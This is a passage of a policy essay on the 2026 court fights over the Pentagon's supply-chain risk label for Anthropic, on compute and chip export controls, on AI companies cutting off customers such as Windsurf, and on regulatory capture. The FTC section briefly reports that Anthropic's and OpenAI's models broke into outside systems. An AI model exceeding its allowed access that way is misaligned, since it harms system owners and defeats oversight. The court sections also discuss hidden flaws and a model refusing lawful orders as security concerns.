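As a further safeguard, Section 3252 requires the secretary to tell committees of Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. The Pentagon's own regulations also require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk first.

Both statutes require an official to give written reasons and tie them to a test set in advance, as reformers want for AI restrictions generally. But Hegseth's public order went beyond them both. The government's lawyers later conceded that he had no statutory authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

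### Two cases, side by side

| Date in 2026 | San Francisco: section 3252 and the public orders | Washington: section 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues | Anthropic asks for review |
| March 26 | Lin grants interim relief | |
| April 8 | | Three judges refuse interim relief |
| May 19 | | Oral argument |
| July 30 | Hearing on final judgment | |
| August 27 | Anthropic wins on most claims | |
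| September 25 | | Anthropic loses, 2–1 |
| October 13 | | Anthropic asks for a rehearing |

Lin's March order suspended Trump's directive, Hegseth's directive and the section 3252 designation, but still let the Pentagon replace Claude by ordinary, lawful means. In April the Washington judges weighed what they called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. They agreed only to speed up the case. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that contractors therefore still could not use Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

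Lin's order suspending the measures while the case proceeded made a large practical difference. Before the order, more than a hundred business customers had asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The government later cited the company's growth between April and June as proof that the label had done little harm. Lin replied that this growth was weak evidence because she had suspended the measures by then.

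In Washington, the designation stayed in force for more than six months before the court decided whether it was lawful. Turkish parties typically waited far longer, about seven years, for a ruling from the European Court of Human Rights, but six months is still a long time to be out of a market where developers release new models every few weeks.

### Why Lin found retaliation

Lin read section 3252 as a law about covert sabotage by an "adversary", but Anthropic had stated its terms openly and argued for them. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential enemy of the United States by asking probing questions or insisting on contract terms.

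She also examined Michael's warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented technical evidence, which the government did not dispute, that it could do neither. Once the military has installed a model, Anthropic can't alter it, switch it off or see how soldiers use it. To change the model's behaviour, the company has to train a new one, which the department and its cloud providers test before they install it.

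By the summer the government was now arguing that a future version of Anthropic's technology might contain hidden flaws. It also conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque, which left only its claim that it could not trust the company.

The safeguards in section 3252 did not work as Congress intended. Hegseth declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them. He sent six identical letters to congressional committees, which lacked the discussion the law requires. Michael, who negotiated against Anthropic in the contract talks, wrote the risk assessment in place of the under secretary for intelligence.

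Several other facts suggested to Lin that the security reason was a pretext. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security only days before he declared it a danger. Michael's memo came one business day after Hegseth announced its conclusion. On March 4, two days after Michael called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", he emailed Amodei about the contract to say "I think we are very close here." In April, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

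Lin assessed the free speech claim using the same two steps as the *Mt. Healthy* test. Anthropic could prove a retaliatory motive fairly easily because Michael had cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memo as one reason the risk had grown. The government failed to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without going public. Anthropic's two restrictions had been in force for two years without causing alarm, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

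The judge rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded the constitutional separation of powers, and ruled in favor of several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none at all. But she held that Anthropic was entitled to have the designation set aside, not just sent back for better documentation. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

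### Katsas's opinion and Henderson's dissent

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He began with Anthropic's description of how it builds Claude. The company disables some tasks outright, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons. It also trains Claude on a constitution, a set of principles that include respect for privacy and political freedom. Amodei had written that this training gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality".

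Katsas concluded that Anthropic encodes restrictions that stop Claude from doing things the company wants to prevent. He noted that these restrictions had blocked requests from government users more than once. A recent dispute over whether Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation overseas had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform when needed. He found "ample support" in this evidence for the view that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems, whether the Pentagon or its contractors had put it there, was a risk the statute covers.

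He dealt with the constitutional claims more briefly in his summary of the ruling. He said the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair chance to contest them. It had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term it considered essential, not because the company supported more regulation of AI. Weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job, he wrote, and Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", as quoted in Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

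In their questions at the May hearing, Katsas and Rao had likewise suggested that unpredictable technology, together with a lack of trust in the supplier, might be enough to justify the label. Katsas said that the model might not work as the government wanted, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

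Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing, dissented because she thought Anthropic did not fit the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk. If she is right, Anthropic can win without proving retaliation, because the power covers only the risks that Congress defined. Her reading would also protect later targets better than a finding about motive, since it would limit every secretary, including one who does not reveal a motive on social media.

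### Why did the two courts differ?

The two statutes differ most in that one refers to an "adversary" and the other to "any person". Lin's main statutory argument, that an open disagreement over contract terms doesn't make a supplier an adversary, is much weaker under a law that covers anyone. Both courts could therefore be right about the statute each considered.

But the phrase "any person" identifies who may create the risk without defining the risk itself. In Section 4713, "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage, malicious additions and the extraction of data, and these examples suggest hidden wrongdoing. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. If a restriction that a developer openly trains into a model counts as manipulation,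 the statute covers any developer whose model refuses requests. An official could then choose a target from nearly all developers, as in the earlier example of a loose test that 45 of 100 would fail.

The judges also reviewed different acts. Lin had to rule on the government-wide ban and the boycott as well as a designation. The ban and boycott were much harder to defend as security measures, since they reached agencies such as the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates the mortgage finance companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The Washington court ruled only on Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, a narrower measure that looks more reasonable even if the same dispute produced it.

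The two rulings share some facts, but the judges drew opposite conclusions from them. One blocked request in Lin's record came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude instead of the government one. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing suggested that anyone there thought it was deliberate. In the dispute over the military operation, an Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier about Claude's role. Michael identified no attempt to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Katsas thought Anthropic might fail the military in wartime, while Lin thought the company had fixed a software problem and asked a question.

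Lin and Katsas were also partly discussing different dangers. Lin showed convincingly that Anthropic could not interfere with a model the military had already installed. Katsas was concerned that values Anthropic trains into a model before delivery could make it refuse an order without any further action by the company. The lack of a back door does not address this concern. Lin's better answer was that the Pentagon tests each model on its intended tasks, and the government offered no evidence that these tests would miss such a problem.

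Both courts were applying the same First and Fifth Amendments, so the statutes can't explain why their constitutional rulings differed. Lin held that the government must hear from a domestic company before imposing such a label, unless there is real urgency. She relied partly on a ruling that the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier in favour of the Chinese company Hesai. Katsas accepted notice after the fact. Anthropic told his court that it did not receive the determination itself until March 19, ten days after it sued. The Pentagon's answer to its request for reconsideration did not arrive until early June. It is hard to see why a prior hearing was impossible when the military planned to keep using Claude for up to six months.

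The result on the speech claim depended largely on how each judge described what Anthropic had said. Katsas asked whether the Pentagon had punished the company for supporting AI regulation, and found that it had acted because Anthropic refused to sign. Lin asked whether officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public during the negotiations, and found that they had repeatedly complained about that criticism in their own statements.

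One strong piece of evidence for Katsas's version is that on February 24, two days before Amodei's statement, Hegseth threatened to make the designation if Anthropic refused the terms. But Amodei had already published a long essay on the subject in January and given a newspaper interview in February, so the threat does not show that speech played no part. Lin's argument is stronger overall because Michael included the press coverage in the official reasons, though the refusal probably mattered too.

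The ultimatum is troubling even on Katsas's account, because an official who threatens to find a security risk unless a supplier signs by Friday is using the finding as leverage. If Anthropic was likely to sabotage its models, signing would not have removed the risk. The government itself argued in Lin's court that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said.

Most of these disagreements involve how much judges should defer to the government. Both courts accepted that judges should give weight to its views on national security. The Washington majority took the Pentagon's prediction largely as given and asked whether there was support for it. Lin compared the prediction with what officials had done before and after they made it. Courts can uncover a pretext only with her approach, because an official hiding a motive will nearly always offer a prediction that some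 evidence supports. But a judge who uses it may misread an awkward email and overturn a sound decision about a risk that the military understands better.

Party loyalty does not account for Henderson, whom the first President Bush appointed, or for the unsigned April order refusing interim relief, which came from a panel that included her. It could explain the positions of Katsas and Rao, whom Trump appointed, and of Lin, whom President Biden appointed.

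### Would refusing to buy have been enough?

The government's case can be made more strongly than Hegseth made it. An AI developer shapes how its model responds to situations nobody has listed, and even the developer can't fully predict the results. Testers can check only the situations they think of, and war produces others, so an army can't inspect a model as thoroughly as it can a truck. Nor can it simply own the model outright, because it needs regular new versions and so depends on the developer's goodwill for years. A supplier that has said its conscience forbids certain lawful missions has a motive to make its next model worse at them, and a single refusal at the wrong moment could get people killed.

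Declining to buy Claude directly also does not remove it from the weapons and planning systems that contractors have built on it. Section 4713 allows the Pentagon to exclude a product from contractors' systems too. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), a fellow of the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute who filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

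The best reply is that the Pentagon may be this cautious but did not need a security designation to act on its caution. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier, and Hegseth had told him that there were many to choose from. The department could have let its agreements lapse and added a clause to contracts for sensitive systems barring the use of Claude in those systems. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observes that the department chose a rarely used statute over its ordinary procurement channels.

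Lin also pointed to the normal rules on barring contractors, which limit subcontracts with a barred company. Those rules exempt ordinary commercial products, which might include Claude, but a contract clause would have closed that gap. The Pentagon never explained why such a clause would not work, though the law required it to consider such measures first.

The reply is also stronger on motive. Any developer can put hidden flaws into its next model, and a real saboteur would sign whatever the Pentagon asked and keep quiet. Anthropic refused openly, which gave the military a warning and time to stop using its models. If the designation was based on the ability to alter a model, it fails the same-facts test, since every other supplier has that ability. If it was based on Anthropic's refusal, there is no close comparison, because Hegseth said that the other suppliers had never raised such concerns.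 But in that case the Pentagon could have dealt with most of the problem by not buying from Anthropic, and the public label mainly added a penalty.

### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk.

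As of November 20, the full court had not decided whether to take the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) argues that it probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are thin evidence for a forecast. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain under section 4713, while Lin's ruling remains in force against the section 3252 designation, the boycott and the government-wide ban.

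### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

Another agency has treated Anthropic more like its competitors. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the commission was looking into possible consumer protection violations and wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Both companies had recently disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, so the commission had similar grounds for questioning each. This counts against the idea that the whole government was singling out Anthropic.

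Later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the commission said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Outsiders can't compare the demands without knowing who received them and what they covered. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models, so even an impartial inquiry can put pressure on a company. The subpoenas are weak evidence about the Pentagon's motives, because different officials issued them months later, under a different law and after new incidents.

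## Can a cutoff of computing power be aimed at a competitor?

A cutoff of computing power can be aimed at a competitor, and the US government openly restricts chips to slow down Chinese AI companies. Companies also use cutoffs against competitors. Anthropic, the target of both government actions in 2026, had cut off a customer in 2025 because OpenAI was reportedly about to buy it. How easy this is depends on who imposes the cutoff and where in the supply chain they do it.

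### Where a developer can be cut off

A developer has to buy or rent chips, so the chipmaker is the first company that can refuse it. Nvidia, which sells most AI chips, can favour one buyer in a shortage by delivering to it sooner. A developer's existing chips keep working, so the harm from losing a supplier builds gradually over months. The government could in theory also intervene in domestic sales. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Defense Production Act lets the president allocate materials, which could include reserving scarce chips for companies that meet licensing conditions. It considers this unlikely because no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War.

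The Commerce Department can require a licence to export chips, and it can impose that requirement immediately by private letter, as it did with Nvidia in 2022. A cloud company can disable a customer's account within minutes.

Companies that build products on another developer's model also depend on that developer. Their software sends requests to the model through an interface called an API, and the developer can revoke one customer's access or limit how much it uses. The customer can still train its own models, but it may lose the product it was selling.

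| Point of cutoff | Who decides | Speed | How precise | Appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sale of chips | Chipmaker | Months | One buyer | Contract or competition law |
| Export licence | Commerce Department | Immediate for new shipments | A type of chip, a country or one company | A senior official in the same department; very limited court review |
| Cloud rental | Cloud company | Minutes | One account | Contract or competition law |
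| Access to a model | The model's developer | Minutes | One customer | Contract or competition law |

Cloud companies and model developers therefore have the best tools for stopping a dangerous user and for hurting a single competitor, and they can use them for either purpose without anyone's permission.

### The Entity List

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury departments decides which companies go on the Entity List, and it can list a company that has broken no law. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, the committee must reasonably believe that the company is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved.

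The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* lets the committee add a company by majority vote but requires a unanimous vote to remove one. In a hypothetical case, four agencies consider a harmless company, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. The chance that at least three vote to list it is under 3%. If the company is listed anyway and asks to be removed, the chance that at least one agency objects is 59%. The gap is narrower in practice because real agencies share intelligence and tend to make the same mistakes, but the rule still makes a mistaken listing harder to correct than to avoid.

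A listed company can ask in writing for its removal, and the committee normally votes within 30 days after its chair forwards the request. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to higher committees and finally to the president. The company can't do this or use the department's ordinary appeals procedure. The committee must also check regularly whether the grounds for each entry still apply.

American developers have some protection from being listed. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) widened the grounds for listing, it said it would not use the new authority against US persons. But other export controls can still affect them, since the June 2026 order restricted Anthropic's models without listing the company.

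Listing a company also doesn't necessarily stop it. In January 2025, the bureau listed the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.AI, for allegedly helping to modernise China's military. The company said this had no factual basis. By late 2026, it was working on a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers), according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

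### Renting chips abroad

Chinese developers could get around the chip controls by renting advanced chips from a data centre abroad, in Malaysia for example. Quartz (2026) reported in May that the bureau had reaffirmed that sellers need a licence to supply such chips to companies headquartered in China, even for use elsewhere. But the bureau had taken the position in 2009 that supplying computing capacity was not an export, according to a law firm's briefing, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

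A new rule, in force since November 19, 2026, closes much of this gap. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the bureau says the rule is meant to stop foreign actors from using American computing technology to threaten national security, for example through weapons development or cyber-espionage. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

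Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers later, and that networked data centres can count as one. Data centres that already had these customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence to keep serving them.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in 2024, on 2,048 chips with about the same score. The rule therefore applies to clusters far smaller than those used to train today's frontier models.

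The rule's restrictions depend on where a customer has its headquarters, not on whether a developer has done anything dangerous. Recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt. Officials will review licence applications case by case, so a harmless company might still get approval. But the bureau says the restrictions will "undermine the ability" of companies from these countries to train advanced models. Nationality is a crude but workable substitute for evidence about conduct, because American officials can hardly inspect what a Chinese company does with rented chips, and the Chinese state can compel that company to help it. However, restrictions based on nationality also cover legitimate rivals.

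American cloud companies may gain from another part of the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers must now obtain a licence before sending advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the recipient is a US-headquartered company and the seller files monthly reports. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs licensed chips to compete with an American one in the same city. The exemption has a security reason, since American authorities can supervise an American company more easily.

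People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. They also said that Z.AI's next flagship model was late, and one of them partly blamed safeguards that American developers had built against distillation. The new rule could delay the model further, into 2027. Chinese developers are thus under pressure from both the US government and their American competitors, so it is hard to tell how much each has slowed them.

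### Licences for a share of revenue

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed an export licence to sell China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier controls. In August, President Trump announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips to China in return for licences. He said he had first asked for 20%.

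The arrangement was legally doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. But Nvidia had little reason to sue, since it could have lost the licence if it won.

Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not published a regulation to put the payment into effect. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million in sales of the chip for the quarter that ended in October 2025, so the government's share would have been at most $7.5 million.

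The government then found another way to charge for sales to China. In January 2026, it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell China the H200, a chip nearly seven times as powerful as the H20 by the measure in the export rules. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists the conditions, which include enough supply for American buyers and independent testing in the United States. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that tariffs on chips of that performance rose at the same time. Nvidia's chips come mostly from Taiwan, so the testing brings them through American customs, where the government can collect a 25% import duty without taxing exports.

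Officials argued that selling chips to China would keep its developers dependent on American technology. That is a reason to grant export licences, but not to charge for them, because a payment doesn't change what a buyer can do with a chip. Officials who can ask for money can also ask for something else, such as a company's political support, and the company would find that just as hard to refuse.

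The government has also used the Entity List as a bargaining tool. In September 2025 it extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. That November it suspended the new rule for a year in exchange for China suspending export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). This may have been a good bargain, because American manufacturers need those minerals, but the companies that benefited had not become any less dangerous.

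### Windsurf, OpenAI and Chinese-owned customers

In June 2025, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic cut most direct access to its Claude models for Windsurf, a start-up with a popular coding tool. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that the main reason was reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He thought it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI, and added that Anthropic was short of computing power.

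Windsurf said it had wanted to pay for the full capacity. The American Bazaar reported that Windsurf also did not get direct access to the new Claude 4 models on launch day, although three competing coding tools apparently did. A shortage explains why Anthropic had to turn some customers away, but not why it chose Windsurf. The OpenAI deal then collapsed, Google hired Windsurf's leaders, and another start-up, Cognition, took over the rest of the company. Anthropic restored Windsurf's access within days. Windsurf still had the same product, so the prospect of OpenAI's ownership was clearly why Anthropic had restricted its access.

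Anthropic revoked OpenAI's own access to the Claude API a few weeks later. It said OpenAI's engineers had used Claude's coding tool before the launch of GPT-5, in breach of terms that forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product. OpenAI replied that it had used the API for ordinary benchmarking and safety work (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). It called the decision disappointing and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API (The Decoder, *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*). Anthropic said it would keep allowing access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. This exception matters because a ban on testing competitors' models would make the same-facts test much harder to apply.

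In September 2025, Anthropic also barred companies from using Claude, wherever they operate, if they are more than half owned by companies from China or other countries where it does not sell Claude. It cited security, arguing that governments in those countries could force the companies to share data or help intelligence services. It also said the companies could use distillation to improve their own models and compete with American companies. China's foreign ministry objected to the politicisation of trade and technology.

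In February 2026, Anthropic offered evidence for the worry about distillation, accusing Moonshot and two other Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. The evidence also suggests that the people most determined to misuse a model can get around an ownership rule, while a law-abiding subsidiary in Singapore loses its access.

In the Windsurf and OpenAI cases, Anthropic openly refused to help a competitor, which most companies are free to do. It did not claim that the customer was dangerous, so it was not using safety as a pretext.

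### Can the excluded company sue?

Contract law rarely protects a customer from being cut off, because the supplier usually writes the contract. When Amazon cut off Parler in January 2021 with about a day's notice, Parler sued, arguing that the contract entitled it to 30 days. It also accused Amazon of favouring Twitter, a competitor with similar violent posts. A federal judge in Seattle refused to order Amazon to restore service while the case continued. The contract allowed Amazon to suspend a customer immediately for a breach, and Parler had not denied being in breach. The comparison with Twitter failed because Amazon did not host Twitter's feed and so could not have suspended it. Parler was offline for about a month. A large AI developer can negotiate better terms than Parler had, but a start-up usually can't.

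American competition law is not much more useful. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court held that a company may generally choose its customers unless it is trying to create or maintain a monopoly. The main exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the court held a dominant ski resort liable for ending a profitable partnership with a smaller competitor. The court later described that case as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. Windsurf would have struggled to show that Anthropic had monopoly power, because OpenAI and Google sold competing models.

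European law gives an excluded company a better chance. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Google's refusal to let an app for finding car chargers work with Android Auto, its software for cars. The court held that a dominant company that has opened a platform to outsiders may break the law by refusing one of them, even if the outsider could survive without it. The dominant company can still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security. The same reasoning could apply to a cloud service or an API, but the excluded company would first have to prove that the provider is dominant. The ruling also came more than six years after the app's developer first asked for access, which would be far too late for an AI start-up.

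### Cloud companies that compete with their customers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent computing power to AI developers and also make models that compete with theirs. A cloud company gains from cutting off a customer if the extra profit from its own models exceeds the rent it loses plus any fall in the value of its stake in that customer. These potential losses protect Anthropic, which rents from Amazon and Google and has received billions in investment from both. A promising start-up with a small cloud bill and no such investor has less protection. A provider can also disadvantage a customer without cutting it off, by giving its own laboratory new chips first, and outsiders would struggle to tell this from an ordinary shortage.

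Developers can protect themselves by using several cloud providers, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, but moving a large training run is slow and expensive. Owning chips is safer. Google designs its own, and Meta and xAI have built their own data centres, so no cloud company can shut them down. They still depend on suppliers for new chips, but the chips they already have would keep working.

This also limits what cloud cutoffs can do for safety. Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies enforce rules for governments, but this scheme cannot reach a dangerous developer that runs its own data centre. It burdens developers that rent computing power, including harmless ones, while leaving out some of the largest and most capable developers.

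### Notice periods and emergencies

One possible remedy is a duty of non-discrimination, which would require a cloud company to apply the same safety rules to its customers as to its own AI division. This would make the same-facts test a legal obligation. It would not require the company to share scarce chips equally, a requirement that would be hard to enforce.

The duty suits cloud rental better than access to models. A cloud provider can rent servers to a competitor without giving away its technology, but a developer that has to sell a competitor access to its model may be helping it copy the model through distillation. Z.AI's delay suggests that controls on distillation have an effect, so an absolute duty to sell would remove a useful defence.

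The law could also require AI companies to give notice before cutting off a customer. A 2019 EU regulation required online marketplaces and app stores to give business users reasons and 30 days' notice before ending service to them, with exceptions such as repeated breaches of the terms. A similar rule for AI would have given Windsurf several more weeks to find another supplier.

A dangerous customer, though, can do a lot in 30 days. In that time, 10,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed perform about 10²⁵ operations, the amount of training computation above which EU law presumes a model poses systemic risk. Someone using a stolen model could copy it elsewhere in much less time, and a cyberattack may be over within hours.

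The notice period should therefore apply only to commercial cutoffs, and a provider should be able to suspend a customer immediately if it has evidence of serious danger. Providers would then be tempted to call every cutoff an emergency. To discourage this, the law could require them to keep the customer's data intact and to send their evidence to an independent body the same day. If the evidence did not support an emergency, the provider would have to restore the service for the full notice period and compensate the customer for the interruption. Honest providers would sometimes have to pay for mistakes, so the compensation should be small enough that they don't hesitate to suspend a customer when the danger is real.

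## How do established companies turn licensing against competitors?

An incumbent with influence over a licensing authority could use it against any company in the industry, whereas a cloud company can cut off only competitors that are its customers. In other industries, incumbents have used licensing against competitors most effectively when they sat on the licensing board or could object to a newcomer's application. But regulation can also help incumbents without their having planned it, so it is hard to prove that they captured the regulator, even though the allegation is easy to make.

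### Why an industry might want regulation

Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He reasoned that a politically powerful industry doesn't simply demand cash because a subsidy attracts new companies, and the existing ones then have to share it. Control over entry keeps the gains with existing companies, so he predicted that every industry with enough political power would seek it.

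Legislators go along with this because each customer of a protected industry loses too little to study the issue or organise against it. The companies stand to gain a lot, and they can offer a political party votes and money.

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not approved any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The number of federally licensed road carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to 16,000 in 1959, even as the freight they carried grew enormously. Railways also used state rules against trucks. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with trains. A heavy truck does the same damage to the road however many stations it serves, so the rule fails the same-facts test.

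Stigler's statistics were weaker than his examples. He expected large and urban occupations to win licensing laws earlier, but conceded that his results were "not robust", and more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. In his own data, the biggest companies don't always gain the most. Under the American quotas on imported oil, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they processed and the largest only 3.8%, because small companies had more influence in politics than in the market. An essay in ProMarket on the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article praised it but listed overclaiming as its first weakness.

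### Expertise, jobs and fixed costs

A regulator needs people who understand the industry, and most of those people work in it. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, supports licensing but warns that the federal government lacks the machine-learning expertise found in companies and universities. An agency without its own testers has to ask developers which dangers are serious and how to measure them. They may answer honestly and still recommend the tests that their own models pass. Licensed private auditors would have the same problem, since they would need the same experts.

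An official who hopes to work for a regulated company later has a reason not to offend it now. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, give the example of a member of the Federal Communications Commission who cast pivotal votes in several decisions that favoured industry, then left for a senior job at a company the commission regulated. A long ban on such moves would reduce the temptation but make it harder to recruit officials, especially in AI, where the companies pay far more than any government.

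Fixed compliance costs can exclude competitors even if the regulator is honest. Suppose a licence costs every developer $10 million a year in testing, security and legal work, and developers earn 10% of revenue in profit before paying for it.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly revenue | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Compliance cost | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.1% | 20% |
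| Profit before the cost | $1 billion | $5 million |
| Profit after the cost | $990 million | Loss of $5 million |

If two such small developers close and all their customers move to the large one, its extra profit covers its entire compliance cost. An incumbent can therefore gain even from a costly rule.

The economist Sam Peltzman gives two examples of rules that favor large companies, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Large drug companies can afford to prove a new medicine safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which tightened the rules for American banks after the financial crisis, led many smaller banks to leave the business. Peltzman accepts that such rules may do more good than harm overall, so the damage to competition has to be weighed against the safety they provide.

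### What would prove capture?

Carpenter and Moss think people allege regulatory capture far too readily. They compare it to convicting a son of murdering his father because neighbours heard the two arguing a few days before the death. Critics of American railway regulation, for example, have long quoted an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney told a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things". But this was a prediction by one interested lawyer, and it isn't evidence of what the commission later did.

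They define capture as an industry deliberately and repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. To prove capture, a critic has to offer an account of the public interest that others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from it in the industry's favour. The critic also has to show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a substantial part of it. Evidence that the industry benefited is not enough because, as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, every regulation redistributes income, so some group will always benefit.

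Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard will miss some real cases of capture because intent is hard to prove. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting it in the United States, but they have doubts even about that case. They distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no regulation or starting again, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without cancelling them. They expect most capture to be weak. If so, the right response is usually to repair the agency rather than abolish it.

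Their standard is a good one for accusing a particular agency, but it is too demanding for designing a new agency. A legislature can keep a company's managers off the board that licenses the company's competitors without proving that they would abuse the position.

### Dentists against teeth-whitening kiosks

In North Carolina, practising dentists used the state's dental licensing board against cheaper competitors. By law, they held six of its eight seats, and other dentists elected them. In about 2003, salons and mall kiosks began whitening teeth for much less than dentists charged. Rosch describes the board's response in *In the Matter of the North Carolina Board of Dental Examiners*, a Federal Trade Commission decision.

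Many of the dentists who complained to the board mentioned the low prices, but few mentioned possible harm to customers. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling 29 sellers and manufacturers to stop, and from 2007 it sent letters in response to complaints without investigating them. It also urged mall operators not to rent space to the kiosks. Many sellers left the market, although the board could not give them orders. It could only ask a court for an injunction or refer a case to a prosecutor, but some recipients believed the letters had the force of law.

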